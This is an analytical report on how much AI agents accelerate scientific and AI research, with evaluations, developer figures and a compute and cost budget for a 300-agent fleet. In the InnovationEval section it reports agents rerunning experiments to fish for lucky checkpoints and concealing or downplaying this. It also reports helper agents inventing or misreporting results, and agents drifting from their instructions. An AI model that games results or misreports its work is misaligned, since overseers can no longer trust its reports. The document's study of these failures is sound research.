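Agents also disagree about how to analyse data. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, 30 agents running on three models planned a reanalysis of the same study of bacterial RNA. They proposed 18 different workflows, and 29 of the 30 plans differed from the published one. Several of these may be good, but if agents use different ones, a difference in method can look like a difference between genes. Someone should choose one workflow before dividing up the work.

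### Forty-five papers for $800 a month

Gusev and Bernal Neira, researchers at Purdue University, wanted to know what agents would do with almost no guidance. They gave the agents access to papers and software and a scope, which could be one topic or a whole field. They told the agents to make useful progress and not to stop, but supplied no scientific ideas.

Most of the runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything ran on one machine, through four subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total. Thousands of agents took part, though the subscriptions' usage limits kept them idle much of the time. At per-token prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

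The agents produced material for 45 papers: 22 on an area of optimization, 15 on quantum algorithms for optimization, and eight in the physical sciences. Twenty-two were complete drafts, and the rest were notes or parts of a longer document. The agents also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments on catalysts, which no one has carried out. Most of the claimed results are incremental, such as a sharper bound on a known quantity, but in a few drafts the agents claim to settle published conjectures.

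Gusev and Bernal Neira had checked only part of the output and found no major scientific error in that part. Agents working without memory of the original work had reviewed every result, and some results have proofs in Lean. At three working days for each of the 53 papers and programmes, a full review would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is probably too short.

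At $150 an hour, 160 days of review would cost about $190,000, more than twelve times the cost of producing the research at per-token prices.

Checking would also limit the speed-up. Suppose one researcher could write three such papers a year, and so would need 15 years to write all 45. The agents took about a month, and a person then needs a little over seven months to check the results. If every paper holds up, the work is done about 22 times faster. Even if the agents finished instantly, the speed-up would rise only to 25. If a proper review takes ten days per paper, the speed-up falls to about 7, and if half the papers also fail, it falls to half that.

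Review can be divided among people, so a larger human team finishes it sooner. At three days per item, eight full-time reviewers could keep up with this swarm, and 50 could keep up with six such swarms, provided they know the fields. Someone else would have to do the 50 reviewers' other work. Once all the reviewers are busy, adding agents only lengthens the queue.

Scientists who use AI in more ordinary ways report the same shift. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week makes a scientist at most 1.2 times as fast, and less if a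 quarter of the saved time goes to checking. The survey relies on the scientists' own estimates, and few of them were likely running hundreds of agents.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model of why the human part of the work doesn't shrink. A project consists of E decisions. A share ν of them are new, meaning that the agent can't guess what the person wants. The human effort is

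H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

Here c_v is the effort of checking, c_c the effort of correcting mistakes, and c_d the effort of splitting the project into pieces, each averaged over the decisions. A project twice as large therefore takes twice the human effort. Better agents reduce the numbers in the brackets, but in the model the effort still grows in proportion to E.

An example project has 1,000 decisions, of which 300 are new. As in Liang's simulations, specifying a new decision takes one unit of effort and correcting a mistake takes two. The ordinary agents get 95% of routine decisions and 30% of new ones right. The better agents get 99% and 70% right and also catch four-fifths of their own mistakes. Splitting up the project is assumed to take no effort.

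| Human effort | Ordinary agents | Better agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifying the 300 new decisions | 300 | 300 |
| Checking all the decisions | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting mistakes | 490 | 39 |
| Total | 840 | 359 |

If a person working alone would spend one unit on each decision, the better agents make that person 2.8 times as productive. Even perfect agents that need no checking could raise this only to 3.3, the limit Amdahl's law gives for a serial share of 30%, because the person still has to specify the 300 new decisions. The equation doesn't include the number of agents, so a person has as much to do with 300 agents as with 200,000.

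Liang's model only partly fits the Purdue experiment. Research at the edge of a field should have a high ν, yet Gusev and Bernal Neira specified almost nothing beyond the scope. The agents chose the problems and found the ideas, just as agents found the idea behind the zeta bound without help from Anthropic's mathematicians. The model leaves out agents that pursue their own goals, which seems a serious omission for research. The two researchers were left mostly with the checking, c_v, which did grow with the output.

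Liang also counts only mental effort, which leaves out laboratory work and clinical trials. For a new drug, these may take longer than everything else.

### Whether machines can do the checking

In Liang's calculations, when 30% of decisions are new and results can't be checked automatically, each decision takes 0.37 units of human effort. Perfect automatic checking reduces this to 0.08, mainly because agents can then find and fix their own mistakes.

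Lean removes most of the work of checking a proof, but it doesn't establish that the result is new or that anybody needs it. People also have to compare the formal statement with the paper's claim, which Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet done.

Checkers that agents write for themselves deserve less trust. In one Purdue project, agents built a program to certify lower bounds for 289 optimization problems and reported success on 269. A later audit, also by agents, found that the program had accepted invalid steps. After repairs, only 188 of the 269 bounds passed, and new calculations raised the number to 203. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but their proofs were invalid.

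Agents found that fault, and every other known error in the Purdue corpus, before a person had looked at the work. This counts in favour of agent reviewers, although nobody knows what they missed. Human reviewers also miss most of the errors planted in papers as a test. But agent reviewers tend to miss the same errors as each other, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes. Gusev and Bernal Neira reduced this problem by having one company's model check the work of another company's model.

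They also suggest a way for people to keep up without reading everything. Experts check a random sample of what the agent reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat this whenever the models change. If experts check 60 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the accepted claims are wrong. This should be very useful to a small actor, because sixty checks are enough for a thousand claims or a million, so human effort doesn't have to grow with the output the way it does in Liang's model.

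Sampling gives the average quality but doesn't identify the wrong claims. A 5% error rate may be fine for choosing which papers to read, but not for choosing a patient's treatment or for a long proof in which every step depends on the one before.

No reviewer, human or AI, can tell from a database alone whether a cholesterol change harms brain cells. Laboratories can test many ideas at once, as PerturbAI did when it disrupted 1,947 genes in 74 mice. Pooling experiments in this way, or having robots run them, would let a laboratory test far more of the agents' suggestions, but each experiment would still take as long as the cells need to respond.

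## Whole research projects, and a large developer's own figures

Besides checking finished results, research requires deciding which ideas to test, how much evidence is enough, and when to give up on an approach. In 2026, two groups tested whether agents can make these decisions alone. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on what agents do in laboratories where people still make most of these decisions.

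### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced the shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask that paper's authors to grade the result like a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

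In the summer of 2026 they did this with two papers. One was about how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a prediction model for tables have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could start helper agents. Each had six days, $3,000 for inference, rented chips for experiments and several AI reviewing tools.

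The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

The research itself scored poorly. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. In the detector project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

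### Which failures more copies would cure

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the agents' logs. More copies would help with some of them much more than with others.

The strongest argument for running extra copies is that the agents fail to backtrack. The detector agent tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, then spent the rest of its six days on a paper about why nothing worked. Six copies, each required to spend two days on one approach, would at least have tested every idea properly. The agent could have started fresh helpers to do this but rarely did, so a person or an ordinary program would have to impose the rule.

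The agents also managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their inference budget unspent, although neither paper met the agents' own standard. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Running more copies would repeat such mistakes, but a simple daily allowance might prevent them.

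Over several days, the agents drifted from their instructions, cutting short the assigned exploration and exceeding the page limit in both papers. One extra agent with a short checklist could probably catch much of this. The main agents already caught five cases in which their helpers had invented or misreported results.

Poor judgement about what counts as publishable research is harder to fix. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but tested them on small sets of synthetic or hand-picked examples and presented the failures as findings. Copies of a model share its standards, so 300 of them would often accept the same weak evidence.

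The remaining problem was that the agents weren't creative when something went wrong. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of designing a better experiment. David Africa, who co-wrote the personas paper, noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. Starting copies of the agent in different directions might preserve more ideas, but at least one copy would still have to work out how to rescue an idea that had failed its first test.

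A large fleet might produce a good paper by luck. None of the five runs did, including two trial runs with reasoning switched off, but that is compatible with a success rate of one in a hundred. At that rate, 300 independent runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one good paper. Inference alone would cost up to $900,000, and somebody would have to find the good paper. If an expert needs a day for each, reading all 300 would take more than a working year.

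AI reviewers could do the sorting if they were reliable, but nobody has established that they are. The agents' own reviewer was right to reject the two papers that experts graded, but it never accepted any draft, so this doesn't show that it can tell good papers from bad. Another tool recommended accepting some early drafts.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had done the work. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol makes it less likely that the results depend on one model or one set of tools. In October, AI reviewers in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) likewise gave five agent-written papers higher marks for correctness than for novelty.

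### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a measurement instead of an expert's opinion to test whether an agent can invent a machine-learning method that works as well as one people recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported the early results in October.

The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 hadn't seen the paper. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access. An agent that matched SDPO's improvement over the existing method would score 100%.

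On a generous count, Sol scored 35%. But its method slowed training, and part of the gain came from repeating almost the same run until one did well by chance. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the score at 15%, and even this seems to have come from techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 had also repeated its runs, "purely to fish for better checkpoints" in its own words, and mentioned this only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its repeats. A larger fleet would make this problem worse. If a worthless method is tested five times with noisy results, the best result is typically 1.2 standard deviations above the average. With 300 tests, it is typically 2.9 above. Someone who sees only the best result could easily mistake it for a discovery.

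The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without naming it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and in a separate test Fable 5 didn't match it even when given the paper's text. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no trouble keeping experiments running, but that apparently isn't enough to make a delicate method work.

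InnovationEval has so far used only one invention. It can't test whether a model would have invented something it has already read about, so each new generation of models must be tested on a new paper. Fable 5's result may also be too low, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues cite this limit in explaining why they didn't test the model. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

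### What OpenAI's agents do all day

At OpenAI, people set the priorities and delegate pieces of the work to agents, rather than asking them to run whole projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in mid-August the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of a human researcher. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours than people worked.

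OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher in October. That is about 46 agent-hours a day, or 1.9 agents running continuously for each researcher. An organization with 20 researchers and 300 agents would have 15 agents per researcher, almost eight times OpenAI's ratio, so a small organization can have many agents relative to the people who direct them.

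The November report also estimates how often agents complete a delegated task without anyone stepping in.

| Time a researcher would need | Success in March | Success in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't describe research as a whole. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, and researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

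A 46% success rate is useful on a single task, but an unsupervised agent with that rate would complete a project of ten such tasks in a row only about once in 2,400 tries. With five independent attempts at each task and a perfect check to pick out a good one, the chance of completing all ten rises to 62%. With ten attempts at each task it is 98%, so under these assumptions 200,000 copies would do little better than ten.

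Real failures aren't independent. If some tasks are beyond the model, repeated attempts at them won't help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

Naam, whose argument about parallel agents rests on diminishing returns, cites a more discouraging pair of figures. OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. These figures presumably come from the charts in the September report, since Naam published them before the November report and the September text doesn't state either ratio. The September report does say that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. It also says that the company's computing power had grown significantly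 since 2025, so agents may not account for all of the 1.6-fold growth.

Tokens measure how much text the models process, and they exaggerate the growth in labour because agents did almost no work at first. If the agents' running time had also grown 124-fold, to 3.1 workdays per researcher, it would have started at 0.025 workdays. The combined labour of people and agents would then have grown about fourfold, from about one workday to 4.1. Getting 1.6 times the experiments from that increase is a much better return than the growth in tokens suggests. If running time grew more slowly than tokens, labour rose by even less. The number of experiments also doesn't show whether researchers now choose better ones.

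### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Anthropic has published several measures, which give very different impressions. The company reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher achieves, but others at METR disagree.

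The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The news site gentic.news, drawing on the same material, reports that a March poll of 130 research staff gave a median estimate of about four times the usual output with Claude Mythos Preview. By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below a factor of two.

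METR staff then spent eleven weeks at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how quickly Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks before and after October 2025.

| Measure at Anthropic | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Code merged per day | 8 |
| Staff's estimate of their own output | about 4 |
| Company's estimate of research speed | just below 2 |
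| Pace of improvement on benchmarks | 1.9 |

The speed-up factor shrinks as the measure gets closer to finished research, and the lowest figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives it a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a lower estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, below the factor of two at which a speed-up is easy to tell from luck.

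Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's estimate also didn't come from a controlled experiment. But METR saw the redacted material and wasn't paid by Anthropic, so its estimate deserves more weight than a staff poll.

The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in this measure, which weights tasks by the human time they take, not by how much they matter.

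### If judgement and chips are already the limit

These results may mean that agents have already removed the easy delays, and that human judgement and compute for experiments now limit the speed of research. If so, an actor with 300 agents would get most of the benefit agents can offer, and 200,000 agents would spend most of their time waiting for instructions or chips.

The shadow evaluations support this reading, since agents failed to make good use of their spare money and time. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in August, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, people struggle to review all the code Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law.

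The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which accompanies the shadow evaluations, applies the same law to AI research as a whole. By that law, a project runs 1.98 times as fast if agents do half of the work a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before. This is close to what METR found.

OpenAI's experience also provides direct evidence that researchers have plenty of uses for extra chips. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If the company had been short of ideas, it would have left more of those chips idle.

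On this reading, the large developer is still far ahead, but its lead comes from its chips and people rather than its agents. A small actor would gain more from another good researcher or access to more chips than from another hundred agents.

### If the missing skill is on its way

The other reading is that today's agents lack research judgement just as earlier ones couldn't debug a program. On this reading, once a model has that judgement, each copy becomes a researcher instead of an assistant, and the number of copies matters much more.

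The speed of improvement is the best argument for this. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks more than doubled in seven months. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps Claude chose in research sessions with those a person had chosen. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a single good step is easier than noticing that a whole project is heading nowhere, but the comparison does test a form of judgement.

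OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and its researchers credited those ideas to people. For the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. At Anthropic, METR found no case of AI making a highly significant contribution on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers there spoke of "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

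Most of the negative results also come from models that their developers have since replaced. The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and InnovationEval's clean test used Sol and Fable 5. A newer model can make a large difference. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. But the task was scored and people were in charge, so the pilot gives little evidence about judgement.

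In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the newest, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The first reading describes 2026 better, but its two limits, the agents' judgement and the supply of chips, may not last equally long. Judgement is improving with each generation of models, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Better judgement would make some experiments unnecessary, but the rest would still need chips. Large numbers of agents would therefore matter first in fields where experiments need little compute, such as mathematics or work on small models. There, 300 agents with good judgement could clearly outperform a human team. In the growth model with λ = 0.5 and no limit on experiments, 200,000 agents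 would be about 26 times as productive as 300. A small actor that depends on open-weight models would also have to wait until one of them had good enough judgement.

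## A worked budget: 300 agents on an open-weight model

Suppose an organization with 20 researchers wants to run 300 agents for a year. It chooses an open-weight model so that no supplier can cut off its access or limit what its agents study. Published figures are good enough for a rough budget, though several steps require assumptions.

### A year at $22 an hour

Wen and colleagues paid about $22 per agent-hour for their nine agents, including small experiments. At that rate, running 300 agents nonstop for a year (300 × 8,760 hours, or 2.63 million agent-hours) costs about $58 million.

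METR values a researcher's time at $150 an hour, which comes to $300,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. A team of 20 costs $6 million and a team of 50 costs $15 million. The organization could hire 193 people for $58 million. An agent-hour costs about a seventh as much as a researcher's hour, but the fleet works as many hours as 1,300 people.

The $22 included the price of using a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6. An actor that runs a downloaded model pays for chips instead.

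### How many chips the agents need

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, which took up to 880,000 agent-hours, gives an idea of how much research agents write:

- 130 billion output tokens ÷ 880,000 = about 148,000 tokens per agent-hour
- 148,000 ÷ 3,600 = 41 tokens a second per agent
- 41 × 300 = about 12,300 tokens a second for the fleet

On the lower estimate of 380,000 agent-hours, each agent wrote 95 tokens a second, and a fleet of 300 would need 28,500.

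One of the strongest open-weight models is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to CoreWeave, which rents out chips, each running copy of K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, even if it serves only one agent.

SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* gives a rate of 8,047 tokens a second per GB300, counting both the text the model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). Agents read far more than they write. In the coding sessions behind the measurement, a typical request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*. At that ratio, a chip produces only about 25 output tokens a second, so the fleet needs about 490 chips, compared with two if all 8,047 tokens were output.

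Research agents may write longer replies. On another test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 wrote 120,000 tokens over 83 turns, or about 1,450 per turn. With replies of that length and the same amount of input, the fleet needs about 150 chips. CoreWeave's test served 32 users on 16 chips, which also works out to 150 chips for 300 agents.

Smaller models need much less hardware. NVIDIA reports that one GB300 can serve 57.5 coding agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives a total token rate for a similar chip, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) gives the typical request lengths needed to convert that total to an output rate. In the best case, vLLM (2026), a software project for running models, measured 2,816 output tokens a second per GB300 with an older DeepSeek model and short prompts.

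| Model and chip | Basis of the estimate | Chips for 300 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300 | 12,300 output tokens a second, short prompts | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 | Number of coding agents per chip | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300 | 12,300 output tokens a second, long prompts | 37 |
| Kimi K3 on GB300 | Two agents per chip | 150 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 | Number of coding agents per chip | 215 |
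| Kimi K3 on GB300 | 12,300 output tokens a second, long prompts, short replies | 490 |

The rest of this budget assumes K3 and 150 chips, though the chip count could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If a GB300 costs the same, 150 chips cost $9.4 million a year, or $3.60 per agent-hour. At SemiAnalysis's listed retail price for the B300, $4.25 an hour, they would cost $5.6 million a year.

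The $9.4 million would pay 31 researchers. Experiments are an extra cost for both people and agents, so the 300 agents are good value if each one, working day and night, contributes at least a tenth as much as a researcher.

The organization could also pay Moonshot to run the model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists Moonshot's prices per million tokens as $15 for output, $3 for new input and $0.30 for input stored from an earlier turn. If 95% of the input is stored and replies average 1,450 tokens, an agent-hour costs about $8.50, of which $2.20 is for output. Rented chips are therefore cheaper if the agents are busy more than about 40% of the time.

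### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to write a token, but one fetch can serve many agents. Adding agents therefore raises total output but slows each agent down. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* measured this trade-off on a slightly older chip. Each chip handled 6,234 tokens a second in total when each agent ran at 30 tokens a second, and 1,247 when each agent ran at 150.

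The number of agents that can write at once is the total rate divided by the speed per agent. The table below starts with hardware that can run 300 agents at the slowest speed. The last three columns estimate research output relative to the first row as speed × N^λ, where N is the number of agents and λ is the parallelization penalty.

| Tokens a second per agent | Agents on the same chips | Output if λ = 0.3 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.75 |
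| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 132 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 75 | 61 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 33 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 12 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.45 |

At λ = 0.5, 12 fast agents do about as much as 300 slow ones. The heavier the penalty, the better a few fast agents do relative to many slow ones. Projects with long experiments should use slow agents, since faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run.

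OpenAI's agents averaged at least 41 tokens a second, so 30 is also too slow for agents that write as much as they did. The estimates of 150 and 490 chips based on K3's token rate assume 50 tokens a second.

The cost per agent can also jump as speed rises. Going from 50 to 75 tokens a second with DeepSeek V4 Pro on a B300 cuts the number of agents by about 90%. The two measurements used different serving software, so better software may remove part of this drop. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) notes that new ways of running this model were appearing almost daily. Anyone renting chips for a year should test several speeds first and retest them every few months.

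### How good the copies are

In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. By October, they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A gap of four to seven months is a reasonable guess for December 2026.

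Forethought roughly estimates that one copy of a model is worth about 100 copies of a model one year older. With open-weight models four to seven months behind, 300 copies would do the work of 20 to 65 copies of the best closed model. Those copies would cost $4 million to $12.5 million a year at $22 an hour each, about as much as the chips for K3. So an open-weight model may save no money, and the main reason to choose it is control. Forethought's estimate is speculative, though, and the newest closed models may cost more than Opus 4.6 did.

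K3 is also slow. On the test with 83 turns, it took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5. Part of the delay came from Moonshot's own service, which an actor running K3 on its own chips wouldn't use.

K3 is roughly level with Opus 4.8, so the experiments with Opus 4.8 are the best guide to what the 300 agents could do. Opus 4.8 improved the NanoGPT speedrun by about 1.5%. It also wrote a paper on language-model personas, but experts rejected the paper.

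### Three projects, three splits

The fleet also needs chips for its experiments. The next table adds experiment compute for three kinds of project to the 150 chips that run the agents. Each speed-up compares researchers working with the fleet to the same researchers working without it. There are 20 researchers in every row except the last, where the developer has 300.

| Project | Chips for experiments | Share of chips that run agents | Likely speed-up |
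| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning a small model against an automatic score | 240 | 38% | 1 to 8 |
| A research question without a score | 205 | 42% | 0.8 to 2 |
| Building a near-frontier model | 5,900 | 2.5% | 1 to 1.2 |

**Tuning a small model.** Suppose a training run occupies one chip for two hours, about the upper limit in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and an agent needs half an hour between runs to read the results and plan the next test. Each agent then uses a chip for 2 of every 2.5 hours, so 300 agents need 240 chips. With five-minute runs, they need only 43, and running the agents themselves takes up 78% of the hardware.

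If the organization has only 20 chips for two-hour runs, 25 agents can use all of them and the other 275 are idle. With all 240 chips, the project costs about $25 million a year, or $9.35 per agent-hour, less than half of what Wen and colleagues paid. Older chips could make the small runs cheaper.

The speed-up depends most on how much tuning people have already done. On a program as heavily tuned as the speedrun, the agents soon run out of easy gains and the speed-up falls towards 1. On an untuned model, the growth formula gives a speed-up of 2.3 to 8 for a team of 20 when experiments are plentiful. If the people would have had the same 240 chips without the agents, the lower figure drops to about 1.5. These figures count each agent as one researcher. Agents work more than four times as many hours as people, but they waste more of their experiments.

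Nobody can predict how much compute an open question without a score will need. One guide is InnovationEval, which gave each agent 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. If the 300 agents split into 50 groups of six, and each group uses 3,000 hours on one question a month, the experiments need about 205 GPUs.

The groups would produce 50 reports a month. If each report took three days to review, seven of the 20 researchers would spend all their time reviewing, and adding more agents would require more reviewers.

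The speed-up depends most on how many of the reports hold up. If the agents reliably take over 30% to 50% of the work and finish it almost instantly, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of 1.4 to 2. If the reports are worthless, seven people's time is wasted on reading them, and the team works at about 0.8 of its former speed (at λ = 0.5). K3 never passed the test in which agents wrote papers on scientists' unpublished ideas, so a slowdown is a real possibility. Starting with five groups instead of 50 would show within a month whether the reports are worth reading.

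The final training run for a near-frontier model similar to K3 would take 5.2 million chip-hours and cost about $37 million. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text, and K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. The estimate assumes 30 trillion training tokens and 10^15 useful calculations per second on each chip, and either assumption could be off by a factor of two.

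At OpenAI in 2024, final runs used about 10% of the computing power for research and development. If the same share applies here, the whole project needs about 5,900 chips for a year and costs $374 million. The 390 chips in the tuning budget would take 18 months to complete the final run alone, regardless of the number of agents.

An actor that can afford this probably has far more than 20 researchers. If it has 300, the agents double its labour. In the growth model with λ = 0.5, its research is then at most about 1.2 times as fast, and no faster if labour can't replace experiments. The result depends most on whether small experiments can replace large ones. As an example where they can't, one researcher Forethought interviewed said that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2.

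### What limits a real developer

Moonshot, which built K3, could run hundreds of copies of its own model. It normally puts out a major release every six months. A new US rule requires licences for much of its access to overseas computing power. In November 2026, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the interval between releases to grow to a year or longer if it loses all of that access. So Moonshot apparently doesn't expect extra agents to make up for the lost computing power.

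This supports the low speed-up for building large models, but only imperfectly, because the overseas chips may also run agents and serve customers. Losing them would then reduce more than the company's experiments. The report doesn't give the share of Moonshot's computing power that is overseas. If the pace of its releases is proportional to computing power, doubling the time between releases implies losing about half of that power. The sources were also anonymous and described an expected delay, not one that had already happened.

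Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of the newspaper's sources blamed part of the delay on better safeguards against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). Agents might help with this shortage of training data. One of Forethought's interviewees thought most of a company's AI workers would be best used to write training data for the next model. But 300 copies of K3 can't simply supply the answers of a stronger model.

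Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 that month. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true for research work, the organization could run its 300 agents on far fewer than 150 chips and spend the savings on experiments.

The chip rules matter to the small organization even if its own supply is safe, because it depends on companies like Moonshot for better models. If Moonshot's releases come a year apart, K3's successor could arrive six months later than planned. During that delay, each copy in the fleet would lose nine-tenths of its value relative to the best closed model, by Forethought's conversion.
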